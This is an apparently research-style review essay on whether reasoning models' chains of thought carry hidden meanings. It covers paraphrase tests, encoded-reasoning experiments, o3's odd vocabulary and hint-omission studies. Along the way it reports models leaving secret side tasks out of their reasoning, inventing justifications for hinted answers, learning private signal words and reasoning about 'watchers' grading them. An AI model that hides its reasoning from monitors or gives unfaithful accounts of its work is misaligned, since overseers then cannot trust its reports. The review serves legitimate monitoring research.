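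Ramji and colleagues go further and describe the new tokens as a reasoning language. They note that the model uses a few of them very often and most of them rarely, in roughly the same proportions as words in natural languages. That is weak evidence, because random typing produces a similar pattern. The shuffling test is also inconclusive, since a model may do badly after any sequence unlike those in its training data. A more direct test would give the model the tokens it had written for a different problem. Errors that fit the other problem would show that the tokens carry information.

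This is still the clearest case of tokens that help the model but have no ordinary meaning. It isn't a full example of the dual-semantics claim, though, because no reader would mistake "C AE F A" for an explanation.

### Ordinary steps in latent reasoning

A model might seem most likely to develop its own meanings in latent reasoning, which passes on vectors instead of tokens, because the vectors are not tied to words that people use. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined two such methods, Coconut and the similar CODI, in small models with six latent steps each.

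On two sets of logic puzzles, the models' answers almost never changed when the researchers made them skip the latent reasoning. The researchers then trained models that could answer with or without latent steps. On the puzzles, Coconut models did equally well either way, and CODI models nearly so. The advantage that earlier researchers had credited to latent reasoning probably came from training on worked solutions. The benefit of the swapped traces may also have come from training.

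School arithmetic did require the latent steps. In one problem, the task was to find the total time needed to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. When the vectors at three of the latent steps were converted into tokens, the most likely tokens were 30, 40 and 70, in that order, which are the results a person would write down.

To check this on a large scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most likely tokens at each latent step for a complete correct solution. Depending on the model, they found one for 65% to 93% of the correct answers, but for only 24% to 36% of the wrong ones. When they searched for solutions to other problems, they found one in 2% to 8% of cases. In all these searches, they could take numbers from the question when a latent step didn't contain them. When they used only numbers found in the latent steps, the rate for correct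 answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, which mostly encoded results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

They also changed a number in the question and checked whether the result at the matching step changed as it should. For the best model on this test, every step of a full solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%. They don't claim this proves the model uses the steps, and they suggest that the readable results may exist only because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions.

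Even so, it counts against the idea that a model's meanings diverge from ours as soon as people can't read its intermediate steps. Most people couldn't read the raw vectors, but researchers often decoded them into the numbers 30, 40 and 70, used with their ordinary meanings. It also fits Levy and colleagues' own hypothesis that learning from human text may bias a model toward human meanings.

### Models that already know English

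The maze models never learned English, and only their training on mazes determined how they used a line such as "create 1 4 c1 c2". Valmeekam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. They rewrote the traces as English sentences, such as "Closing Node with coordinates (8,8)", and trained the model on 50,000 tree mazes.

| Training | Tree | Corridor | Caves | Scattered |
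| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these preliminary results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped traces again brought a large improvement over the untrained model. But training on paths alone brought as large an improvement or larger, except on scattered walls, where every version failed almost completely. The surprising result of the original experiment, a large benefit from irrelevant traces, did not recur. On corridor mazes, only correct traces helped, and every correct path followed a valid trace. On caves, correct traces did worse than no traces. Still, in the one test with a model pretrained on English, the content of the traces seems to have mattered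 more than it did in the small models.

Reinforcement learning alone has also not easily taught pretrained models to use tokens in new ways. When Ramji and colleagues skipped the earlier stages of training, their model scored 82.0% on MATH-500 with the new vocabulary, slightly below the original model, though they think much more training might help. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B with filler in its examples. On multiplication, the model quickly shifted toward filler made of the NATO alphabet, colors and fruits, but filler gave it no lasting advantage on new problems. They also tried and failed to make the model hide work on one question inside sensible reasoning about another.

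These studies show that tokens can help a model even when they have no ordinary meaning. But in nearly all of them, the researchers either supplied the meaningless tokens or trained the model to write them. A reasoning model that writes "144 − 30 = 114, so 114 pens are left" generates this text itself, and the text fits the problem. The fact that models can succeed with dots doesn't tell us whether this model needs the 114 to reach its answer.

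## Whether models rely on the ordinary meaning of their reasoning

Premise 4 of the dual-semantics argument is that real models do not use reasoning tokens according to their ordinary meaning. The premise matters most for models that write fluent, relevant reasoning and answer better because of it. For these models, the evidence includes an argument based on how companies train them and experiments in which researchers reworded or altered the reasoning.

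### What pretraining favors

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah argue that a model's semantics for its tokens "should mimic the semantics that humans would ascribe to those tokens". The argument is in an appendix to their paper on opaque serial depth, in a passage that Redwood Research quotes. In human writing, "114 pens are left" tends to come before sentences about 114 pens, so a network that took "114" for some other number would predict the next line badly. Pretraining therefore rewards using the number as people do. The three derive two conditions from this for calling an intermediate result readable. Training must have optimized it directly to imitate human text or to look good to people, and other training pressures should be weak. They consider a pressure that works against the habits of human text worse than one unrelated to them.

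The argument has a gap, because predicting human text takes more than understanding it. "Colour" on the first page makes "favour" more likely than "favor" on the tenth, but no reader would call this part of the word's meaning. Pretraining teaches a network many such associations along with ordinary meanings, and the network could use either when it processes its own reasoning.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning then rewards results regardless of wording, so it puts little direct pressure on words to lose their ordinary meanings. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect this training to change meanings slowly. When a model passes vectors from step to step, developers can calculate how a tiny change to each vector would affect the result, and training can push the vectors toward values that no person would recognize as meaningful. With tokens, that calculation stops at the sampling step.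 Reinforcement learning instead samples whole tokens and rewards successful attempts, so it searches mostly among texts that the pretrained model might already have written.

A private use of a phrase also requires two behaviors. For "are left" to signal an even division, the model has to write it mainly when the division comes out even, and later passes have to respond to it. Training rewards neither behavior without the other. But if the model already writes the phrase slightly more often in one situation than in another, later passes can start to use the difference, and training can strengthen the pattern. So the argument from pretraining makes elaborate codes unlikely but doesn't rule out small ones.

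New models also learn from the reasoning of older ones. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5, before reinforcement learning. If the earlier models had come to use words in odd ways, Opus 4.6 could have picked up the same usage by imitation.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken the link between reasoning and answer without giving the words a new meaning. In one training example that Anthropic published, Opus 4.6 had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly got *S* = 24 from −½*S* = −12, but the answer key was wrong, and training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The model wrote that the answer was 24, then 48, then 24 again, wrote that it kept putting 48 by accident, and finally answered 48. Researchers traced the 48 to an internal feature that was already active while the model processed the problem statement.

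Here the working kept its ordinary meaning, but the model replaced its result, 24, with a memorized answer, 48. The text presents the two numbers as competing answers, so "24" was not a code for 48. Anthropic often saw this behavior when the answer key was wrong, but did not see it in ordinary pilot use.

### Rewording the reasoning and retraining

The most direct published evidence on premise 4 comes from a paraphrase test that Anthropic has run on several of its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview credits the procedure to Roger, who applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. The worry behind it is that a model might store information in features of the text that readers ignore, such as the choice between a bulleted and a numbered list. The test has four steps:

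1. Researchers collect several thousand mathematics transcripts that the model wrote during reinforcement learning.
2. Another Claude model rewords the reasoning.
3. Researchers take the base model, which has been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, and train one copy on the original reasoning and another on the reworded version.
4. Both copies solve new problems, writing their own reasoning in the way they have learned.

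If the original wording carried useful information beyond its ordinary meaning, the copy that learned from rewordings should do worse.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | March 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Model that reworded them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
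| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025 | Anthropic's own mathematics set |
| Original against reworded | Very close | Very similar | Very similar |

For the later tests, Anthropic changed the instructions to the rewording model, which had been copying large chunks of the original. The Mythos Preview card shows the scores only in a chart, but *Section 4b*, an online summary of that part of the card, reports scores of about 86.4% to 86.6% for both copies. A third copy, trained on transcripts with empty reasoning, scored 16.3%.

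The low score of the copy with no reasoning indicates that the model needed its written working. Otherwise, that copy would have done about as well as the two that scored high. The 2025 experiment also included a copy that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did poorly, so extra positions alone could not replace the reasoning. In the earlier table of predictions for the pens problem, only the ordinary-meaning hypothesis fits a model that still does well after rewording but fails with deletion or noise. Anthropic concludes, slightly more cautiously, that most of the information the model uses on mathematics tasks is "likely human-understandable".

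Using a base model limits what the test can show. A base model has not had the reinforcement learning that would have created a code, so it has no trained response to one, and 9,000 examples may be too few to teach it. In that case, the two copies would score the same even if the original model used a code. Their high scores would still show that ordinary reasoning is enough for most of these problems, but not that the original model solved them that way. A code might also have helped the original model discover good solutions during training, which another model could then learn without the code.

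An average can also hide rare cases. If the model depended on a code in one problem out of a hundred, removing the code would lower the score by at most one percentage point. All three tests used mathematics, where much of the reasoning is equations that rewording barely changes. A code in the choice of variable names or the order of terms might therefore survive. A consistent reversal of a whole concept, such as "good" for "bad", would also survive.

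Anthropic also used transcripts from earlier checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview because the test is expensive. This is a smaller concern, because Anthropic expects that a code would emerge gradually, and most of the reinforcement learning was already done by then.

The rewordings also had flaws. In an example from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the cosecant of 330 degrees. It correctly got −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on" before checking again. The rewording model changed this to "This is wrong", which is false. A copy trained on a similar set of rewordings also wrote "This is wrong" after correct steps of its own, and then continued with the problem. A reader would take the sentence as a report of an error, but there it seems to have worked as a cue to try something else. This resembles Levy and colleagues' suggestion that "I need to reconsider this approach" could mark a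 branch point. But this is a single example, from a model that learned the phrase from inaccurate rewordings.

### Changing the reasoning midway

Other researchers edit a model's reasoning partway through and let the same model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight reached the correct answer.

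One problem asks for a two-digit number *N*. Writing a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original, so 500 + *N* = 9*N* − 12, and *N* is 64. The researchers showed how a model with 14 billion parameters responded to several changes in its working:

- After part of a Wikipedia article about slavery, it wrote that this was about the Civil War and returned to the two-digit number.
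- After a made-up rule about multiplying by nine, it objected that the rule was not quite right and went back to the problem.
- After a correct step from another model, it wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it.
- After the opening of a discussion about biased training data, it carried on with that subject for a few steps before returning.

In each case the response depended on what the inserted text was about and whether it was true. Models recovered from most changes, and many of the scores in mathematics were nearly perfect. At least in some cases, a model keeps its answer after an edit because it detected the error, not because it ignored the text. The continuations also show that a model can use the ordinary meaning of text in the middle of its own reasoning, though they don't rule out that the sentences it wrote itself have a use beyond their ordinary meaning.

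Von Recum and colleagues came closer to testing that. They cut one model's reasoning traces at 30%, made their changes, and had a different model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the second model recovered.

| Model that finished the reasoning | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
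| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The result depended mostly on which model finished the reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did almost exactly as well with QwQ-32B's text as with its own. If each model relied on its own code, another model's text should have made it do worse. The two R1 models learned by imitating the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so they could share a code, but QwQ-32B comes from a different developer. The test is limited because every model could already solve these problems and still had most of the reasoning left to write, so it could make up for anything it failed to get from the first 30%.

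### What a rewording takes away

Rewording caused the most consistent drop in accuracy of the seven changes in mathematics, although scores stayed fairly high. The rewording also removed expressions of doubt, which may explain the drop without a code in the wording or a conflict with Anthropic's results. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before, compared with 6.8% in the reworded text. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences.

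For example, one original trace included the thought that there might be a simpler way to think about the number without splitting it into digits. In the reworded version, this became a statement that the number could be used directly for simplicity. Von Recum and colleagues checked 100 rewordings by hand and judged that they preserved the content. But "maybe" and "let me check" have ordinary meanings too, and a person who received notes without any of the writer's doubts would also check less. The drop in accuracy is therefore what we'd expect if the model used these words as readers do.

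They tested the role of doubt by adding the word "Wait" after their changes to the logic problems. For changes at the 10% mark, this raised the models' recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the change was the opening of an unrelated discussion, 3.0 points when it was a rewording and 0.6 points when it was a correct step from another model. The word helped most when there was something to reject. Readers expect "wait" to come before a reconsideration, and it seems to affect the model in the same way. Calling it a branch marker adds nothing to the ordinary meaning in this case.

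Doubt doesn't explain all the results. Seven of the nine models wrote between 22% and 62% less after a rewording, which fits the idea that they checked less, but the other two wrote more than three times as much. The comparison with the other changes is also not quite fair, because a rewording replaced all the reasoning so far while the others altered a single step. Unfamiliar formatting can lower accuracy even without a rewording. In an exploratory part of the 2025 experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered accuracy by 7%. Retraining avoids this problem because the model gets used to the new style before the test.

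### Whether models detect the changes

If a model depended on the exact wording of its reasoning, it might detect a rewording. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, on questions from science, mathematics and other subjects. They altered half of the reasoning traces and asked the models to identify them. Without a warning that the reasoning might have been altered, the models did no better than chance.

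With a warning, the models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually only slightly above chance, and often not by a statistically significant amount. This was true even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. The models detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they showed no special familiarity with their own style.

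In a further test, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had changed and asked which one. On a set of general knowledge and science questions, the models identified an inserted irrelevant step, whose ordinary meaning didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but identified a reworded or deleted step only a few percent of the time.

This is only weak evidence against a private code. A model can use a feature of the text without being able to report it, just as people respond to a tone of voice they couldn't describe. Researchers have to measure the answers to find out whether the wording matters, as they do in the paraphrase tests. The result does help researchers interpret those tests, since it lowers the chance that models behave differently because they have recognized the interference.

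### The same content in more words

If only the ordinary content of the reasoning mattered, short and long versions with the same content should be equally useful. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compared the two on four models and eight sets of problems. The researchers checked that both versions had the same content using a program that compares the facts, the operations and the order in which results depend on one another, and a language model as a second judge.

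The longer versions usually helped, but only by about 1 to 4 percentage points. The study reports an improvement in 25 of 32 combinations of model and problem set under at least one of the two checks. This standard is lenient if any gain above zero counts as an improvement. Even with no real effect, each check would then show an improvement about half the time, and about 16 to 24 combinations would improve on at least one check. The benefit also depended on how well the longer text was written, so extra length alone doesn't explain it.

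The researchers then replaced every number in the text with a placeholder. On four sets of arithmetic problems, this roughly tripled the advantage of the longer versions. The pens problem suggests a reason, because without its numbers "144 − 30 = 114" shows only that one thing minus another gives a third, while "Take the pens for the office away from the total" still shows what to subtract from what. A person would also find the longer version more useful, so this result gives no reason to suspect a hidden meaning.

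Another result fits ordinary meaning less well. On quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time, naming a possible answer in the reasoning raised the log probability of that answer by 12 to 17 nats. An increase of 12 nats multiplies a probability by roughly 160,000, so the answer must have started out extremely unlikely. But the competing answers did not become correspondingly less likely, whereas a reader would usually take an argument for one answer as an argument against the others. In this test the name seems to have worked partly as a reminder, which helped when the name was right and hurt when it was wrong. The name still referred to the same person or thing, but the model did not use everything the sentence said about it.

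### Published statements on hidden content

Experiments on hidden content have had mixed results. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained language models to encode reasoning steps in their text without readers noticing, and a study in which badly designed rewards unintentionally led models to communicate in hidden ways. They then tried to train a model to hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another, and this failed under every reward they tried. In a different set-up, the model did learn to use a few ordinary words as private signals. This result matters for premise 4 because it shows that reinforcement learning can give familiar words an additional use when the reward favors it, though not that this happens when the reward depends only on a correct answer.

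OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of such concealment in GPT-6 Astra, but it could have missed a code. A paraphrase test with published scores would be more informative because it would measure whether the model works as well when its reasoning is reworded.

A model that doesn't reason in a private code can still leave things out of its reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told models to carry out a secret side task alongside their main one. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic therefore warns that its paraphrase result for Mythos Preview doesn't mean the model always writes down what a monitor would need to know.

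The paraphrase test has not become a fixed part of Anthropic's reports. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on encoded reasoning in its table of contents, although the cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each have one.

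## Reasoning that drifts away from readable language

Anthropic ran its paraphrase tests on reasoning that people could read. A second meaning is more plausible when a model uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways. The best-known case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI hides o3's raw reasoning from users, but it allowed a 2025 study of deceptive behavior to publish excerpts. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), a LessWrong post, quotes several of them, including one in which o3 wrote that somebody might rely only on its tests and then continued "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". On science puzzles, the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as in ordinary human text.

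Other uses of the same words are easy to follow. When o3 wrote "This overshadows user instruction", it went on to explain that a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so "overshadows" must mean something like "overrides". It also wrote of being designed to "disclaim illusions of oversight", where "disclaim" means roughly "deny". But "They may test overshadow" has no obvious meaning. In one set of tests, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", so if the word has a function there, it is as part of a set phrase.

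The evidence is better for words that look more ordinary. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through a stage of training that rewarded performance and came before any safety training. At successive checkpoints, they measured how often the model wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and what it was referring to. It rarely used these words at first, but later it used them more, and more often to refer to something outside the story in the prompt, such as whoever might be checking or grading its work. They had to read many transcripts by hand to find these words, because they don't stand out the way "marinade" does.

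The model has also come to use "Redwood" more broadly, much as people call any vacuum cleaner a Hoover. Across five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment, and often where Redwood Research was not relevant.

These departures from ordinary usage are real but mild. A reader of "watchers—they might run tests" can guess who the watchers are. Some of the change may also come from a shift in topic, because the model wrote more about oversight in general as training went on, and even the plain word "reward" came to refer more often to something outside the story. OpenAI measured only what the words referred to when the model wrote them. The words would have a second meaning only if later passes also used them in that sense.

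### Jose's study and the rerun

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared the legibility of 14 models' reasoning. For DeepSeek's R1, he used 100 hard science questions without their answer options and collected three attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. R1, its sibling R1-Zero and the Chinese open-weight model QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was much more readable. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning. Harder questions also led to less legible reasoning.

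To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut off the reasoning at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. He doesn't specify in the abstract whether this is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. A model that started at 60% would fall to about 28% in the first case and to 7% in the second.

Either would be a large fall, but neither would show that the odd words carried information, because the cut may also have removed readable reasoning that came later. Jose added in a comment on 1a3orn's post that a model may do worse without its usual tokens simply because the text no longer resembles what it would normally write.

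The R1 scores turned out to depend on which company was running the model. Jose had used a host called Targon, and in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) ran the same code with another host, Novita.

| R1's results | Targon | Novita |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

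No reasoning from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's version was least legible, Targon's version was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's. nostalgebraist inferred that Targon had probably set the model up badly, so that much of the gibberish came from a software fault rather than training.

Jose called this "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper doesn't adequately support some of its claims. He still defends a narrower point, that illegible text may help a model even if legible text would help more. He also thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident. In another of his tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely related overall.

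*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a later LessWrong post, reports similar trouble reproducing the behavior in open models and describes the limits of using a language model as the judge. Different judges gave inconsistent scores, and they may have marked down Chinese words that made sense in context. In another test, QwQ was given complete reasoning traces to answer from. It did better with the less legible ones, but this effect disappeared after controlling for length. Jose's study is therefore weak evidence for a private language in open models, and o3 remains the main case.

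### Mixing languages

Open models mix languages, usually in ways that bilingual readers can follow. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from QwQ-32B-Preview. In an English sentence about geometry, the model wrote "相似 triangles", using the Chinese word for "similar". In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, it wrote "undefined" in English, which takes one token, whereas the two Chinese equivalents each take two and are more ambiguous. In both cases, the foreign word has its ordinary meaning.

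The model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, but in only 0.6% of its answers to the English versions. Its base model switched in 14.8% of answers to the Chinese problems. When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens, the model's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but it did better without English on questions from China's college entrance examination. Mixing languages seems to be a habit that often helps, rather than a code that the model needs.

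DeepSeek had tried to suppress the habit. R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, as DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

*reward* = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning).

A trace with 950 English words and 50 Chinese ones would earn a reward of 0.95 for an English question, on top of the reward for a correct answer. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people preferred the more readable text.

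This was early evidence that the most readable reasoning is not always the most useful, but the difference was small. The reward also measures only one part of readability. A string of English words such as "disclaim illusions overshadow" would get the full reward, while a clear sentence with one Chinese term would not. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite this reward, and Li and colleagues even found more switching in R1 than in R1-Zero, possibly because they always took the most probable token.

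### Four explanations

In the 2025 post, 1a3orn listed six possible causes of strange reasoning and gave predictions for each. The table includes three of them and adds a fourth explanation, training applied to the reasoning itself.

| Explanation | Why the odd words appear | What we should see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private notation | They do more for the model than ordinary words | Removing them lowers accuracy a lot |
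| Leftover habit | They happened to occur in attempts that earned a reward | Removing them makes little or no difference |
| Uncorrected drift | Nothing in training favors ordinary usage | Making the model write normally costs nothing |
| Training on the reasoning | Learning to imitate other reasoning text disturbs the model's style | The words are rare before that training |

The word "marinade" appeared less often in tests of o3's alignment, where the model might have had something to hide, than in science puzzles. This fits poorly with deliberate concealment, another proposed explanation.

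If o3's unusual wording were a private notation, it should save tokens, but o3 often repeated itself at length. Abbreviations may not save tokens either. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, DeepSeek V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage with full words took 89. The model was probably imitating the way people take notes. It has also copied a typing error, replacing one character in a Chinese phrase with another that has the same pronunciation. People who type Chinese phonetically can easily make this mistake. The stronger evidence for a notation is that some of o3's words, such as "watchers", have a recognizable use that depends on the context.

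One possible explanation is that the strange words are a leftover habit. Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. In a comment on the post, Schoen quoted Meta researchers who had seen something similar in a programming model. Gibberish became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase later if some attempts containing it succeeded. Jose and Schoen favored a mixed view, in which the words began as accidents but now help the model somewhat, perhaps only by giving it extra forward passes.

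The model's attempts to explain the words fit this view. One user asked o3 to think about "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it had worked out what the phrase meant. o3 counted letters, tried ciphers and looked for synonyms. Then it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, without connecting the repetition to the phrase it was supposed to explain. But o3's failure to explain the words doesn't show that they have no function.

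Even pure repetition could be useful. After one long loop, o3 wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and then returned to the question. 1a3orn suggests that filler may help a model leave an unproductive line of reasoning by putting some distance between it and its earlier reasoning. If so, removing the loops would lower accuracy somewhat, even though the words in them mean nothing.

**Uncorrected drift.** Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this explanation in mathematical form. They define the language drift of a model π as

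LD(π) = E[*D*(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))],

where *x* is a question, *P* is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones), and E is the average over questions. They prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does not. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward, and conclude that developers can't preserve readability at the frontier without losing performance.

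The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the definition covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write first. A model that writes the same reasoning but answers correctly 99% of the time has a drift of about 0.14. If it is wrong one time in a million, its drift is about 1.06, and the drift grows without limit as its error rate approaches zero, though its reasoning hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model writes the faulty reasoning people would write and then answers correctly, it must be interpreting that reasoning differently. But a model could also write correct reasoning in plain English, and their definition would count that as drift too if people rarely write it.

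Their experiments are more informative. When the base model couldn't already do a task, reinforcement learning caused more drift than training on examples did. Separate runs with the same starting model and data also developed different habits. We would expect this if many usages work equally well and training settles on one by chance. DeepSeek's small loss in coding suggests that some of the drift is useful, although adding any second goal to training can reduce performance.

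OpenAI's safety training for o3 included examples of reasoning for the model to imitate. In the few published transcripts from before that stage, loops like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far rarer, but the unusual uses of "Myself" and "Redwood" already appear. The loops and the shifted words therefore probably have different causes, so one explanation may not cover both.

Training on the reasoning itself can also make it more readable. Anthropic did this with its models before Claude 4.5, and it trained at least one later model on transcripts from those models. The readability of Claude's reasoning is therefore weak evidence about what happens when training rewards only the answer.

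### Measurements in 2026

More recent measurements don't show a single trend. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how well weaker models could use stronger models' reasoning. The models with the best performance and the most efficient reasoning ranked lowest on this measure. This could be because they skip steps that a weaker model needs, as an expert's notes often do, so the result isn't evidence that they use words in a different sense.

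Language mixing has increased in at least one OpenAI model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English words, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

Odd usage has also spread to text that users see. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", users' name for the peculiar style of Anthropic's models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means only owners can merge. But someone has built a translator for the style, which would be impossible if its words had no consistent relation to ordinary ones.

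### Testing a single word

Researchers could check whether an odd word has a stable use of its own by stating a rule and trying it on new reasoning, as with "are left" in the pens problem. Suppose the rule is that o3 uses "overshadows" to mean "outranks". In passages where the model uses the word to compare two instructions, replacing it with "outranks" should not change what the model does next, while replacing it with "yields to" should make the model follow the other instruction. If both predictions hold across many different problems, the model is using the word in the proposed sense in later passes. If neither edit changes anything, the word may have no effect there.

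The rule would also have to hold at later checkpoints, since the use of words like "watchers" changed during training.

Retraining, as in Anthropic's paraphrase test, would make the result more reliable. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on o3's original reasoning, a second with each odd word translated by the proposed rules, and a third with the odd words deleted. If the second copy did as well as the first and the third did worse, the words would have a use that the translations capture. If all three did equally well, the words would probably be leftovers with no use. If only the first did well, the rules would be wrong or incomplete, or the exact words would matter for some reason other than meaning.

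Only OpenAI could currently run these tests on o3, because outsiders don't have its weights and have only a small sample of its reasoning. Researchers looked for the same vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model and the obvious substitute, but didn't find it.

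## Whether the same tokens can be both working state and explanation

Readers can see the odd words in o3's reasoning and ask what they do, but omissions are harder to detect. In many of the experiments that people cite against reasoning text, a model took something into account without writing it down. Levy and colleagues treat completeness and shared meaning as separate misconceptions, but people can easily mistake evidence against the first for evidence against the second.

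### Hints that models use and don't mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a well-known test of omission. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favored option A, fake metadata that contained the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, which gave the answer and let the model decide whether to use it.

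When a model used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1's did 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In a further test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for wrong answers that matched a hint. Claude learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer, the hint points to fish and the model writes a long argument for fish.

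None of this requires a second meaning. A student who copies an answer from a stolen note and then writes a page of medical argument for it uses every word in its usual sense, but the page is false as an account of where the answer came from. The argument can only disguise the source of the hinted answer if its words, including "fish", have their ordinary meanings.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful text with incomplete text. A network does many things in parallel, so a sequential text has to leave most of them out. When they tested Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on multi-step questions, many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half of them for some models. This is a fair defense of a text that reports only some causes, but it doesn't defend the argument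 for fish if that argument had no influence on the answer.

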